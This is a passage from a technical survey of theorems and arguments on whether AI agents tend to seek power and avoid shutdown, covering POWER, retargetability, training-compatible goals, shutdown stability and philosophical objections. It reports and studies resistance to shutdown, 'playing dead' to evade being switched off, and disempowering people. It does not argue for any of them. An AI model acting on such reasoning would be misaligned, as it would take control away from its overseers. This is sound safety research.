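Adjusting λ did help when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati raised the share of sabotaged thorough patches from 20% to 80% partway through a run with a target of 5%. During this phase, 6.1% of the chosen patches had planted flaws, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote of the overseers with an adjustable threshold.

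The penalty looked more useful in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures that tests whether agents behave unethically to get ahead. In one game, an agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned 54.0 points on average. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the agent earned 55.5 points. A target of 5% reduced the violation rate to 6.2% but also the reward to 39.5 points, not far above the 35.0 points earned by always taking the safest action. Each setting had only ten runs, and the scores varied a lot between them.

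Because λ rises only after harm has happened, the method suits failures that are frequent enough to learn from and mild enough to tolerate. Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

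## POWER and the theorems that most goals favour more options

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) relies on a correlation between an agent's abilities to pursue different goals. When Turner and two co-authors published the method in 2019, Turner had no formal explanation for this correlation. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the aim of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* was to find out what in the structure of the world produces it.

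Some AI researchers had predicted that highly intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals, and others had replied that this attributed human instincts to machines. To clarify the dispute, Turner and colleagues posed it as a mathematical question: in a given environment, how many reward functions make it optimal to keep options open?

### Options as lists of visits

The paper's running example has eight states, which can be pictured as a warehouse with a delivery robot at a junction. The robot can switch itself off for good, take a corridor west to bays W1 and W2, or take a corridor east to bays E1 and E2. It cannot come back from either side. In the east it can park in either bay or drive between them. In the west it can park in W1, but whenever it enters W2 it has to go back to W1 at the next step.

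To describe one of the robot's options, Turner and colleagues fix a policy and record how often the robot will be in each state, with later visits counting for less. They call the result a visit distribution:

f(π, s) = Σ_t γ^t · (probability of being in each state at step t, starting from s and following π)

This is a list of numbers, one for each state. F(s) is the set of all the lists that the agent can produce from state s, and it represents the agent's options there. With γ = 0.5, three of the states have these options:

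| Start | What the robot does | Discounted visits |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Off: 2 |
| W1 | Stay | W1: 2 |
| W1 | Alternate with W2 | W1: 1.33, W2: 0.67 |
| E1 | Stay | E1: 2 |
| E1 | Alternate with E2 | E1: 1.33, E2: 0.67 |
| E1 | Move to E2 and stay | E1: 1, E2: 1 |

As with empowerment, a second button for "north" adds no options, because it produces the same list as the first. The lists record timing, so reaching a bay one step later counts as a different option.

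A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of visits times reward. If the reward is 1 per step in E2 and 0 in E1, the three options from E1 have values of 0, 0.67 and 1. The optimal value, V*_R(s, γ), is the value of the best option under reward function R.

Alternating between E1 and E2 is never better than both of the other options from E1. Its list in the table equals one third of the list for staying plus two thirds of the list for moving, so its value always lies between theirs. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated, and write F_nd(s) for the set of options that are not dominated. Alternating between W1 and W2 is not dominated, because it is the best way to collect a high reward in W2.

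### From average value to POWER

The starting point for POWER is the average of V*_R(s, γ) over some distribution D of reward functions. But this average includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the visits in each list add up to 1/(1 − γ). POWER corrects for both:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · expected value over R from D of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

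Subtracting R(s) removes the visit at step 0. The remaining visits have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by this total. POWER is therefore an average reward per future step, and it lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

Suppose D gives every state an independent reward, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. On average, one such reward is 1/2, the larger of two is 2/3, and the largest of n is n/(n + 1).

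- **Off:** The robot collects the same reward at every step and has no say in what it is, so POWER is 1/2.
- **E1:** The robot can spend every future step in the better of two bays, so POWER is 2/3.
- **W1:** At steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, the robot can collect the better of two rewards. At the steps in between it is always in W1, either because it parked there or because it had to leave W2, and W1's reward averages 1/2.

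Each of those in-between steps has γ times the weight of the step before it, which gives

POWER_D(W1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

With γ = 0.5, this is 0.611. It tends to 2/3 as γ approaches 0, because only the next step matters then, and W1 offers as much choice there as E1. It tends to 7/12, or about 0.583, as γ approaches 1.

In other environments, a longer view increases POWER. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal companion to the paper, describes an agent that can eat candy now or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. A short-sighted agent has two next states to choose from, so its POWER is about 2/3. A far-sighted agent cares which of the three treats it ends up with, so its POWER is about 3/4. Similarly, if one roommate picks today's ice cream shop and the other picks where they will live next year, the first gains short-term POWER and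 the second gains long-term POWER.

As with the AUP penalty, moves that a far-sighted agent can easily reverse have little effect on POWER. If the agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. The theorems concern a choice between more and less POWER, and they don't predict that an agent will keep accumulating it. The companion piece compares agents to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it. The robot at the junction has more far-sighted POWER than it will have anywhere else, but to collect the reward from its favourite bay it has to drive there and give up the others.

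### What "most" means

These figures depend on D. If D contains only the reward function that gives reward for being off, the off state has the highest possible POWER. Early versions of the theorems avoided such cases by assuming that rewards were independent and followed the same distribution in every state. Turner and colleagues' 2021 version covers every distribution, but compares each one with its own rearrangements.

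A permutation of a reward function keeps the same rewards but assigns them to different states. A reward function's orbit is the set of all its permutations. In the warehouse, a reward function that gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of eight members, because the 1 could be in any of the eight states. W1 has more POWER than E1 in the two members where the 1 is in W1 or W2, and E1 has more in the two where it is in E1 or E2. W1 and E1 tie in the other four, where both have a POWER of 0.

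The paper writes

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥_most POWER_D(s′, γ)

if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour s as favour s′. The orbit just described meets this condition with a draw. Reward functions that pay 1 in two of the eight states form a larger orbit, with 28 members. Of these, 11 favour E1, 9 favour W1 and 8 are ties. E1 wins by two because of the members that put one 1 in W2 and the other in E1 or E2. A robot in the west can collect the reward in W2 only at every other step, while a robot in the east can collect its reward at every step.

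"Most" can therefore mean a narrow lead or even a draw. A distribution over reward functions has an orbit too, made by rearranging the rewards of every function in it. If rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state, rearranging them leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. This is why the uniform example gives a clear ranking of 0.667 to 0.611.

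### The swapping argument

Turner and colleagues say that F(s) contains a copy of another set of options if exchanging some states in pairs turns every list in that set into a list in F(s). Their result on states with more options is:

If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER_D(s, γ) ≥_most POWER_D(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy and 0 < γ < 1, then some orbits strictly favour s.

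In the warehouse, the exchange swaps W1 with E1 and W2 with E2. Staying in W1 becomes staying in E1, and alternating in the west becomes alternating in the east. The east has an extra option, moving to E2 and staying there, because the robot cannot stay in W2.

To see why the result holds, take any reward function R under which W1 has more POWER than E1. Let R′ be the reward function after the exchange, so that E1 pays what W1 used to pay, and so on. Writing P_R(s) for the POWER of state s when R is the only reward function in the distribution, we get

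P_R′(E1) ≥ P_R(W1) > P_R(E1) ≥ P_R′(W1)

The left inequality holds because every useful option from W1 has a copy in the east, and under R′ that copy collects the same rewards. The middle inequality is the starting assumption. The right one holds because the robot could match from E1 under R anything it could do from W1 under R′. Together, the three inequalities imply that R′ favours E1.

Every reward function that favours W1 therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours E1. No two functions share a partner, because repeating the exchange recovers the original function. So at least as many functions in the orbit favour E1 as favour W1. The argument doesn't depend on the probability of any particular reward, so it works for every orbit.

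### Actions that keep options open

The result on actions uses the same exchange. Let F(s | a) be the options left to an agent that takes action a in state s, and let P_D(s, a, γ) be the probability that a is optimal there for a reward function from D. Suppose F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). Then, for every γ from 0 to 1:

- For most distributions, action a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′. This requires that the agent cannot return to s after taking a′.
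- P_D(s, a, γ) ≥_most P_D(s, a′, γ). This requires that, from s, the agent can reach the states that a and a′ lead to only by taking one of those two actions or an equivalent one.

At the junction, the robot has four options if it goes west and six if it goes east, and the six include a copy of the four. Going east therefore tends to be optimal and POWER-seeking, however far-sighted the robot is. Turner and colleagues suggest that the result also applies to an agent in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase leaves strictly fewer options, so optimal policies should tend not to break it immediately, though they may break it later.

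Few environments contain exact copies. Because visit distributions record timing, lengthening the east corridor by one step would break the match. Every option in the east would then start one step later than its counterpart in the west, and an impatient robot might have a good reason to go west.

### Where far-sighted agents end up

Delays stop mattering if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Each option then reduces to the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. The paper calls these shares recurrent state distributions, and RSD(s) is the set of those available from s. The robot at the junction has six. It can spend all its time off, in W1, in E1 or in E2, or divide its time equally between the two bays on one side or the two on the other. Splitting its time between E1 and E2 is again dominated.

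Turner and colleagues prove that if RSD(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated members of RSD(s′), then POWER_D(s, 1) ≥_most POWER_D(s′, 1). They also prove a theorem about where the agent ends up. Let X and Y be two sets of long-run outcomes available from s. If X contains a copy of Y, and the outcomes in X and Y share no states with the other non-dominated outcomes, then

P_D(X, average) ≥_most P_D(Y, average)

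Here P_D(X, average) is the probability that an outcome in X gives the highest average reward. In the warehouse, the theorem implies that most goals favour the east over the west, however long the corridors are.

The corollary that bears on shutdown compares a single state with everything else. Suppose the agent can reach two different states in which it could stay forever, and call one of them x. Then

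P_D(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥_most P_D({x}, average)

This applies to a parking bay as much as to the off state. For most reward functions, the robot has no reason to stay in E1 forever, but it may still pass through E1 on its way to E2. The off state is absorbing, so a robot that would do better to end up elsewhere must avoid being switched off.

The corollary guarantees only that the alternatives do at least as well as x in every orbit. The margin is usually much larger if rewards are independent and follow the same distribution in every state. With uniform rewards in the warehouse, being off is the best long-run outcome for about 24% of reward functions, and this share falls as the number of alternatives grows. In the companion piece's noughts and crosses example, the agent can end the game with one of five moves or play a sixth that keeps five other final positions within reach. All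 ten final positions are equally likely to be the best, so for a far-sighted agent, playing on is optimal for 50% of reward functions and each of the other five moves is optimal for 10%.

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules but let the score be any function of the game's state. If the player goes left, it dies and stays on a "game over" screen forever. If it goes elsewhere, it can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the real Pac-Man score.

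These results depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the robot could choose which of five shelves to sit on while switched off, and the model treated each shelf as a separate state. More than half of the uniformly drawn reward functions would then favour switching off, because the robot could reach more switched-off states than parking places.

### What the theorems assume

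The theorems apply only when the environment has finitely many states and actions, the agent always knows which state it is in, and its policy is optimal. In practice, an optimal policy requires the agent to know how the environment works. Turner and colleagues point out that real tasks are often only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they have not proved this.

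The environment also needs the right symmetry. The average-reward theorem makes this easier to satisfy, since many environments consist of similar parts, such as a building with three identical rooms. Randomness can make it harder to satisfy. Suppose the warehouse floor is slippery, so that a robot heading for one bay ends up in another 30% of the time and then stays there. Switching off still leads to a single certain outcome, but heading for any bay now leads to a mixture of outcomes. Exchanging states cannot turn a certainty into a mixture, so the corollary no longer applies, even though the robot still has more options if it stays on.

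The definition of "most" counts every permutation of a reward function equally, but designers are not equally likely to write each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In a later thesis, Turner (2022) concluded that an agent would very probably resist correction, since most possible goals conflict with ours. That conclusion requires an assumption about which goals agents will actually have, and the counting argument cannot provide one.

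For agents that maximise average reward, the theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They note that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others.

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. To show what this leaves out, the paper describes an agent with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. In another, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and all the rest lead to outcome 5. With uniform rewards and a far-sighted agent, POWER is 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find outcomes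 3 and 4, so in practice it can reach two outcomes from the first state and only one from the second.

Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually follow. By this measure, an agent can gain power just by learning. Before the choice between these two states, its POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows about three of the outcomes, and 5/6 if it knows about all five.

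### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, as a counterexample in the paper shows. An agent can move to one of two states. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, one state has a POWER of 3/4 and the other 2/3, yet moving to the state with less POWER is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

A one-way street with three parking bays produces the same numbers. The robot can enter the street at bay 1 or bay 2, and it can park in any bay it reaches. If it enters at bay 1, it can choose among all three bays, so its POWER is 3/4. If it enters at bay 2, it can choose only between bays 2 and 3, so its POWER is 2/3. But each bay is equally likely to be the best, so entering at bay 1 is right only a third of the time. In the other cases, it delays the robot by one step.

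The average and the frequency differ because the gains are unequal. When bay 1 is the best, entering there earns the robot an extra 1/4 per step on average for as long as it stays parked. When bay 2 or bay 3 is the best, entering at bay 2 gives the robot a single gain that averages 3/8. For a far-sighted robot, the gain from bay 1 is large enough that the average favours bay 1, even though most reward functions favour bay 2. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and the frequency of being optimal to a median.

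This does not contradict the average-reward theorem, which concerns where the agent ends up, not its route. The theorem can't distinguish between the two entrances, because bays 2 and 3 can be reached from both. If the entrances led to separate streets with three bays and two bays, the street with three bays would tend to have more POWER and to be the better choice. Turner and colleagues think that such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

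### Why not use empowerment?

Empowerment, the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it later senses, also measures how much an agent could do without assigning it a particular goal. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because measuring empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose a robot moves between a hub and four spokes and can never stay still. Starting from the hub, it can be on any of the four spokes after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After an even number of steps it is always back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore never settles as the number of steps grows, whereas the hub's POWER approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1, given uniformly distributed rewards.

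Their other objection is that empowerment measures only where the agent could be at one moment, not how choices at different moments combine. For example, a robot might choose one of two rooms and then leave through one of two exits, where it stays. In one building, each room has its own exit. In another, both rooms lead to both exits. In both buildings, the robot could be in either of two places after any given number of steps, so its empowerment is always 1 bit.

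But only the second building lets the robot combine its favourite room with its favourite exit. POWER reflects this because it measures the value of whole sequences of states. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, the robot's POWER before it enters a room is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second.

Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adapted to such cases, perhaps by measuring how much information the agent's actions carry into the whole sequence of later states. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes, because it builds on optimal value and the discount factor. Unlike empowerment, which requires no rewards, POWER has the disadvantage that the designer must choose a distribution of reward functions, and the POWER of every state depends on that choice.

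## What the theorems say about trained agents

The 2021 theorems concern how many reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. But trained agents are rarely optimal, and engineers do not choose the agents' goals at random. To conclude that AI systems will gather power, one also has to show that imperfect agents behave the same way, that training gives them goals that favour keeping options open, that the behaviour carries over to new settings, and that keeping options open means taking power from people.

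### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a condition called retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter can switch its choice from the first set to the second.

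The example is a game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways: the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. For each decision rule, the table shows how many parameter settings make the player more likely to die and how many make the player more likely to survive.

| Decision rule | Settings that favour dying | Settings that favour surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the ending with the highest utility (10, 5 and 0, in any order) | 2 | 4 |
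| Take a number from 1 to 6 and die only on a 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Choose an ending at random, whatever the parameter | none | all |
| Always die | all | none |

The main theorem quantifies this tendency. Suppose that n different rearrangements each turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B, and that the resulting settings are all allowed and all different. Then every orbit of settings contains at least n times as many that favour B as favour A. The proof extends the swapping argument behind the 2021 theorems by matching each setting that favours A with n settings that favour B, instead of just one. In the table, n is 2 for the first rule and 5 for the second. The theorem doesn't apply to the last rule because that rule isn't retargetable.

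The result depends on whether the parameter describes actions or later outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If a rule assigns rewards to actions and takes the best one, at least four times as many parameter settings lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to climb down. The same holds for a simple learner that tries each action and then settles on the one that seemed best. If every action except climbing down were fatal, a rule retargetable over actions would therefore tend to kill the player, while a rule retargetable over later outcomes would tend to keep the player alive. The theorem supports a tendency to survive only for agents that choose actions by their long-run consequences.

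The agent's competence also matters. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards can make it go elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli compare it with an agent that has learned to explore four rooms and gets rewards for a key in the first room and a sword further on. They argue that if this agent stays for the key, it will go after the sword when the two rewards are swapped. But their list of outcomes also includes finishing with both items, and an agent that knew how to do this would leave the room whichever item had the larger reward. They speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method must be able to train agents for many different tasks.

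This extends the theorems well beyond perfect agents, but the result is still a count of settings, and a designer uses only one. If the designer of a game-playing agent rewards it only for staying at the start, any reasonable training method will produce an agent that stays there. We can infer little about this agent from the fact that other rewards would have produced a more adventurous one.

### Goals that fit the training

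Training rules out many goals. For example, an agent that learned to want the opposite of what its designers rewarded would perform badly, and training would change it. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the goals that remain. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in all the states it visited during training.

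An agent's behaviour during training can fit more than one goal. In the simple platform game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, trained agents ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it has learned a reward function drawn at random from the compatible set, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can no longer reach any state from its training. Because the rewards of the new states had no effect on training, rearranging those rewards always gives another compatible reward function.

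The proof swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit indefinitely. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. V is the expected discounted number of visits to the other state, with no discount on the next step. If V is above 1 and shutting down was optimal before the swap, it is not optimal afterwards. With n such states, there are n different swaps. The retargetability theorem then implies that, leaving aside ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

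Suppose the delivery robot is in an unfamiliar building with nine parking bays, and γ = 0.9. If it reaches a bay at step k and stays there, V = 0.9^(k−1)/0.1, which is above 1 for any bay up to 22 steps away. If all nine bays are that close, the robot does better by staying on under at least 90% of compatible goals.

Part of this result depends on how shutdown is rewarded, not on the number of options. Suppose a robot has a single bay, one step away, so that V = 10. If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the robot prefers shutdown only when its reward is more than ten times the bay's, which has a 5% chance. The chance would be 50% if the robot received the shutdown reward at every step, as in the 2021 model. It would also be 50% if the robot received the shutdown reward only once but all rewards were uniform between −1 and 1, because the robot usually prefers shutdown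 when the bay's reward is negative. Extra bays reduce the share of goals that favour shutdown in all three versions, but a designer who wants to know how strongly an agent will resist has to model the timing and range of the rewards correctly.

The assumption that the goal is drawn at random is harder to defend. The definition of a compatible goal does not limit rewards in levels the agent has never seen, so the set for CoinRun also includes goals such as standing still in every new level or jumping into the nearest pit. An agent with a goal drawn at random from this set would seldom run to the end of a new level, but the trained agents did, so training evidently favours some compatible goals over others.

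### Turner's later objection

Turner later rejected using counts of goals to predict how trained agents behave. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, he has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. During training, reward determines how strongly each update reinforces what the agent has just done. The agent need not end up with that reward function, or any other, as its goal.

Turner later endorsed a more general objection to such counts as well. Neural networks trained on 992 four-digit sums can solve sums they have not seen, even though almost all functions that fit those examples get nearly every other sum wrong. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the networks never to learn to add. Turner now describes both his power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

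Trained agents could still tend to avoid shutdown, even if counting the possible goals that favour survival is a poor guide to what agents learn. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level had an unintended goal, but it also had to stay in the game to reach it. This argument relies on the goals that training produces rather than on most possible goals favouring survival, so the evidence for it has to come from trained agents.

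Turner's objection was only to the idea that ordinary language-model training will produce scheming systems by default. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and said he was still worried about people giving AI agents large-scale projects.

### When an agent that accepts shutdown keeps doing so

Krakovna and Kramar assumed a complete break between training and use. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (2024), Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna started with an agent already known to accept shutdown and asked what happens after a small change. An extreme example of such an agent is one whose reward is zero when it is off and negative otherwise. It switches itself off as soon as it can, so it is safe but not very useful.

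Shutdown here means entering a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. The designer chooses which states count as safe, and could require, for example, that the agent shut down within five minutes or without having created other agents elsewhere. An agent passes if it reaches a safe state soon enough.

Their first result covers nearly optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose that in the original setting, every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the optimum does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it does not "play dead". They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares the rewards and transitions of two settings, even if the settings have different numbers of states.

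An agent plays dead when it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. Suppose the delivery robot normally switches itself off after its last delivery, and an engineer adds a sleep mode that gives exactly the same reward. Sleeping forever is then also optimal, but a sleeping robot never reaches the safe state and could wake up later. The engineer has barely changed the rewards and transitions, yet if the robot sleeps forever, the average time to shutdown goes from a few steps to infinity. A designer therefore has to check for states that are nearly as good for the agent as being off, as well as whether the new setting resembles the old one.

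The second result covers agents with a fixed policy that responds smoothly to its inputs, and it doesn't require a reward function. Gunter and colleagues have language models in mind. A state is the model's input in numerical form, where similar texts have similar numbers, plus some further information about the situation. An action is the next piece of text. In their example, a user asks how to copy a file, and the model could give the right command or one that sends other files to a remote computer. A slight change in the question's wording should change the probability of each answer only slightly. Gunter and colleagues prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs change. The limit depends on how quickly the model's behaviour settles in the original setting.

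These results don't conflict with the one about training-compatible goals, because they concern small changes and that one concerns a complete break. Neither covers moderate changes, which are what most deployments involve. The guarantee for nearly optimal agents also requires knowing the reward function the agent pursues, so it doesn't cover an agent that has learned an unintended goal nobody has identified. And an agent can meet this definition of safety while temporarily resisting shutdown or influencing the people who decide whether to stop it, as long as it eventually shuts down.

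### When options cannot be ranked

The theorems discussed so far mostly concern agents that collect rewards over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used a more general setting to ask whether power is useful for most goals. His agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from there.

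To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function in advance, and give zero probability to complete indifference. He then compares four definitions of power:

| Position X has more power than Y if | When choosing between them, a random agent is |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | more likely to choose X |
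| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set, so X extends them in every direction | almost certain to choose X |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | at least as likely to choose X |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside X's set | more likely to choose X |

Under some idealisation, several familiar goals fit these definitions. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which has the same results as being dead, so survival offers at least as many lotteries as death. Free information also removes no lotteries, because the agent can ignore it.

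The theorems apply less clearly to resisting shutdown. If a robot disables its off switch, it can no longer bring about the outcome in which its operators keep control. If that is a separate outcome in the model, each choice leaves open an outcome that the other rules out, and we could rank the two choices only under the definitions that allow relabelling.

Tarsney proves that many positions cannot be ranked without more information about the agent's goals. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. Position Y lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

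An agent that likes three outcomes equally and gets nothing from the fourth has an expected utility of 1 in X and 5/6 in Y. An agent that likes only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/3 in X and 1/2 in Y. X is therefore better for agents that are easy to please, and Y is better for those that are hard to please. Both kinds of agent are compatible with Tarsney's conditions, so no complete ranking of positions can predict what a random agent will choose.

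Comparing X and Y by POWER requires assuming a distribution of rewards, which this argument was meant to avoid. If the four utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average best value is exactly 0.6 in both positions. Under other distributions, either position can have the higher average.

Tarsney thinks the gap matters less for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Having that much power is almost as good as possible for every utility function, so an agent might give up a lot or take large risks to get it. His results predict much less in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is dangerous and closes off other options. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how dominant a future AI system could become, which the theorems don't address.

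### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions make the claim that power is useful trivially true. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, more of it helps by definition. Tarsney replies that even simple results have consequences for behaviour. If one position extends another's lotteries in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the first position.

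According to Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Gallow, who writes about what he calls instrumental divergence, agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options. But he argues that disempowering people might not preserve them, since a world without capable people offers fewer agents to interact with. An agent could also tend to choose acts that leave options open without tending to make those options as secure as possible.

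People can close off an agent's options, most obviously by switching it off. Whether the agent gains by weakening them depends on how much they help it and how much they threaten it. Tarsney makes a related point with a group of friends ordering a pizza. Each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and refuse to defer, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. So the theorems do not imply that an agent will conflict with people, but conflict becomes more likely when its goals differ from theirs.

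Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of AI risk often run together:

- **Goal realization:** certain things, such as money or power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

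Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people who want some power do not want to rule the world. An argument that AI systems will cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that the systems would care too little about the harm to avoid causing it.

He argues that the 2021 theorems do not show this, even granting that agents will avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. This is right, but resisting shutdown is also a problem in itself. As Gunter and colleagues point out, an agent that seeks power in other ways but accepts shutdown can probably do only limited damage, because people will stop it once they notice. An agent that resists shutdown removes this protection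 against every other mistake in its design.

Thorstad's Dreamland example splits the single "off" state into many, as did the example of the robot that could choose which shelf to be switched off on. The agent moves freely among harmless states in which it counts sheep, but can never leave them. With enough of these states, most reward functions favour going there. Either adding such states is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent will see that they are all much the same, in which case counting states was misleading all along.

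One reply is to count only differences that the agent's goal could depend on. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their work on Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on the items the player holds and not on every detail of the screen. If sheep-counting states all have the same features, adding more of them makes no difference. But this version requires knowing which features a trained agent's goal depends on, so Dreamland still rules out predicting from the shape of the environment alone.

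Thorstad's last objection to the theorems is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. There are many other crimes he could commit against her, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of them, but this doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal. Similarly, if an agent accepts shutdown, most rearrangements of its values might favour resistance even if it never came close to learning any of them.

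Restricting the count to training-compatible goals answers this only in part, because Krakovna and Kramar still draw from those goals at random. Tarsney instead defends the argument by saying that uncertainty is enough. If nobody can be confident before deployment that training has removed a tendency to seek power, even a moderate chance of that tendency in a superintelligent agent would be alarming. He does not claim that the goals of real systems are anything like random, and he is unsure whether aligning those systems will be difficult. His disagreement with Thorstad is therefore about how reliably training produces the intended goals.

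Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this, partly because language models understand moral instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal is evidence that the model recognised the instruction's unstated limits, which a simple game-playing agent could not do, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do given the opportunity. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with harmful aims would have no reason to announce them.

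*The Veto Variable* lists the settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies with symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under the training-compatibility assumptions, and reinforcement learning in small grids. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

For language-model agents, the user's instruction corresponds to the parameter in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, since changing it redirects the agent to a different task. Researchers could therefore test the prediction by varying the instruction in a fixed environment and recording how often the agent takes access or resources that the task does not need. They would have to include tasks for which extra access is useful but not authorised, because an agent faces the choice that the theorems describe only when taking more would help.

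## One small world scored by every measure

The measures of remaining options come from different fields, and researchers usually explain each one with an example that suits it. Scoring one world with all of them makes their differences easier to see. The world below is made up for this comparison and small enough to check by hand.

A delivery robot has four buttons, and what they do depends on where it is. At its starting point, each button leads to a different place:

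- **Off:** The robot is off for good, and none of the buttons has any effect.
- **A:** This wing has two rooms. Two buttons lead to each room, so the robot can stay or switch rooms whenever it likes.
- **B:** This wing has four rooms and one button for each.
- **C:** This is a ledge. One button leads to a room in B, and the other three send the robot over the edge into Crash, an absorbing state.

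The robot could stay forever in any of eight end states: Off, Crash, the two rooms of A and the four rooms of B.

| Measure | Off | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viable actions, if only Crash is a failure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Viable actions, if Off is a failure too | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Highest discounted entropy of a safe policy, γ = 0.9 | 13.86 | 13.86 | 13.86 | 12.48 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards, γ near 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
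| Two-step empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.32 |
| AUP penalty for going there | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| AUP penalty, losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

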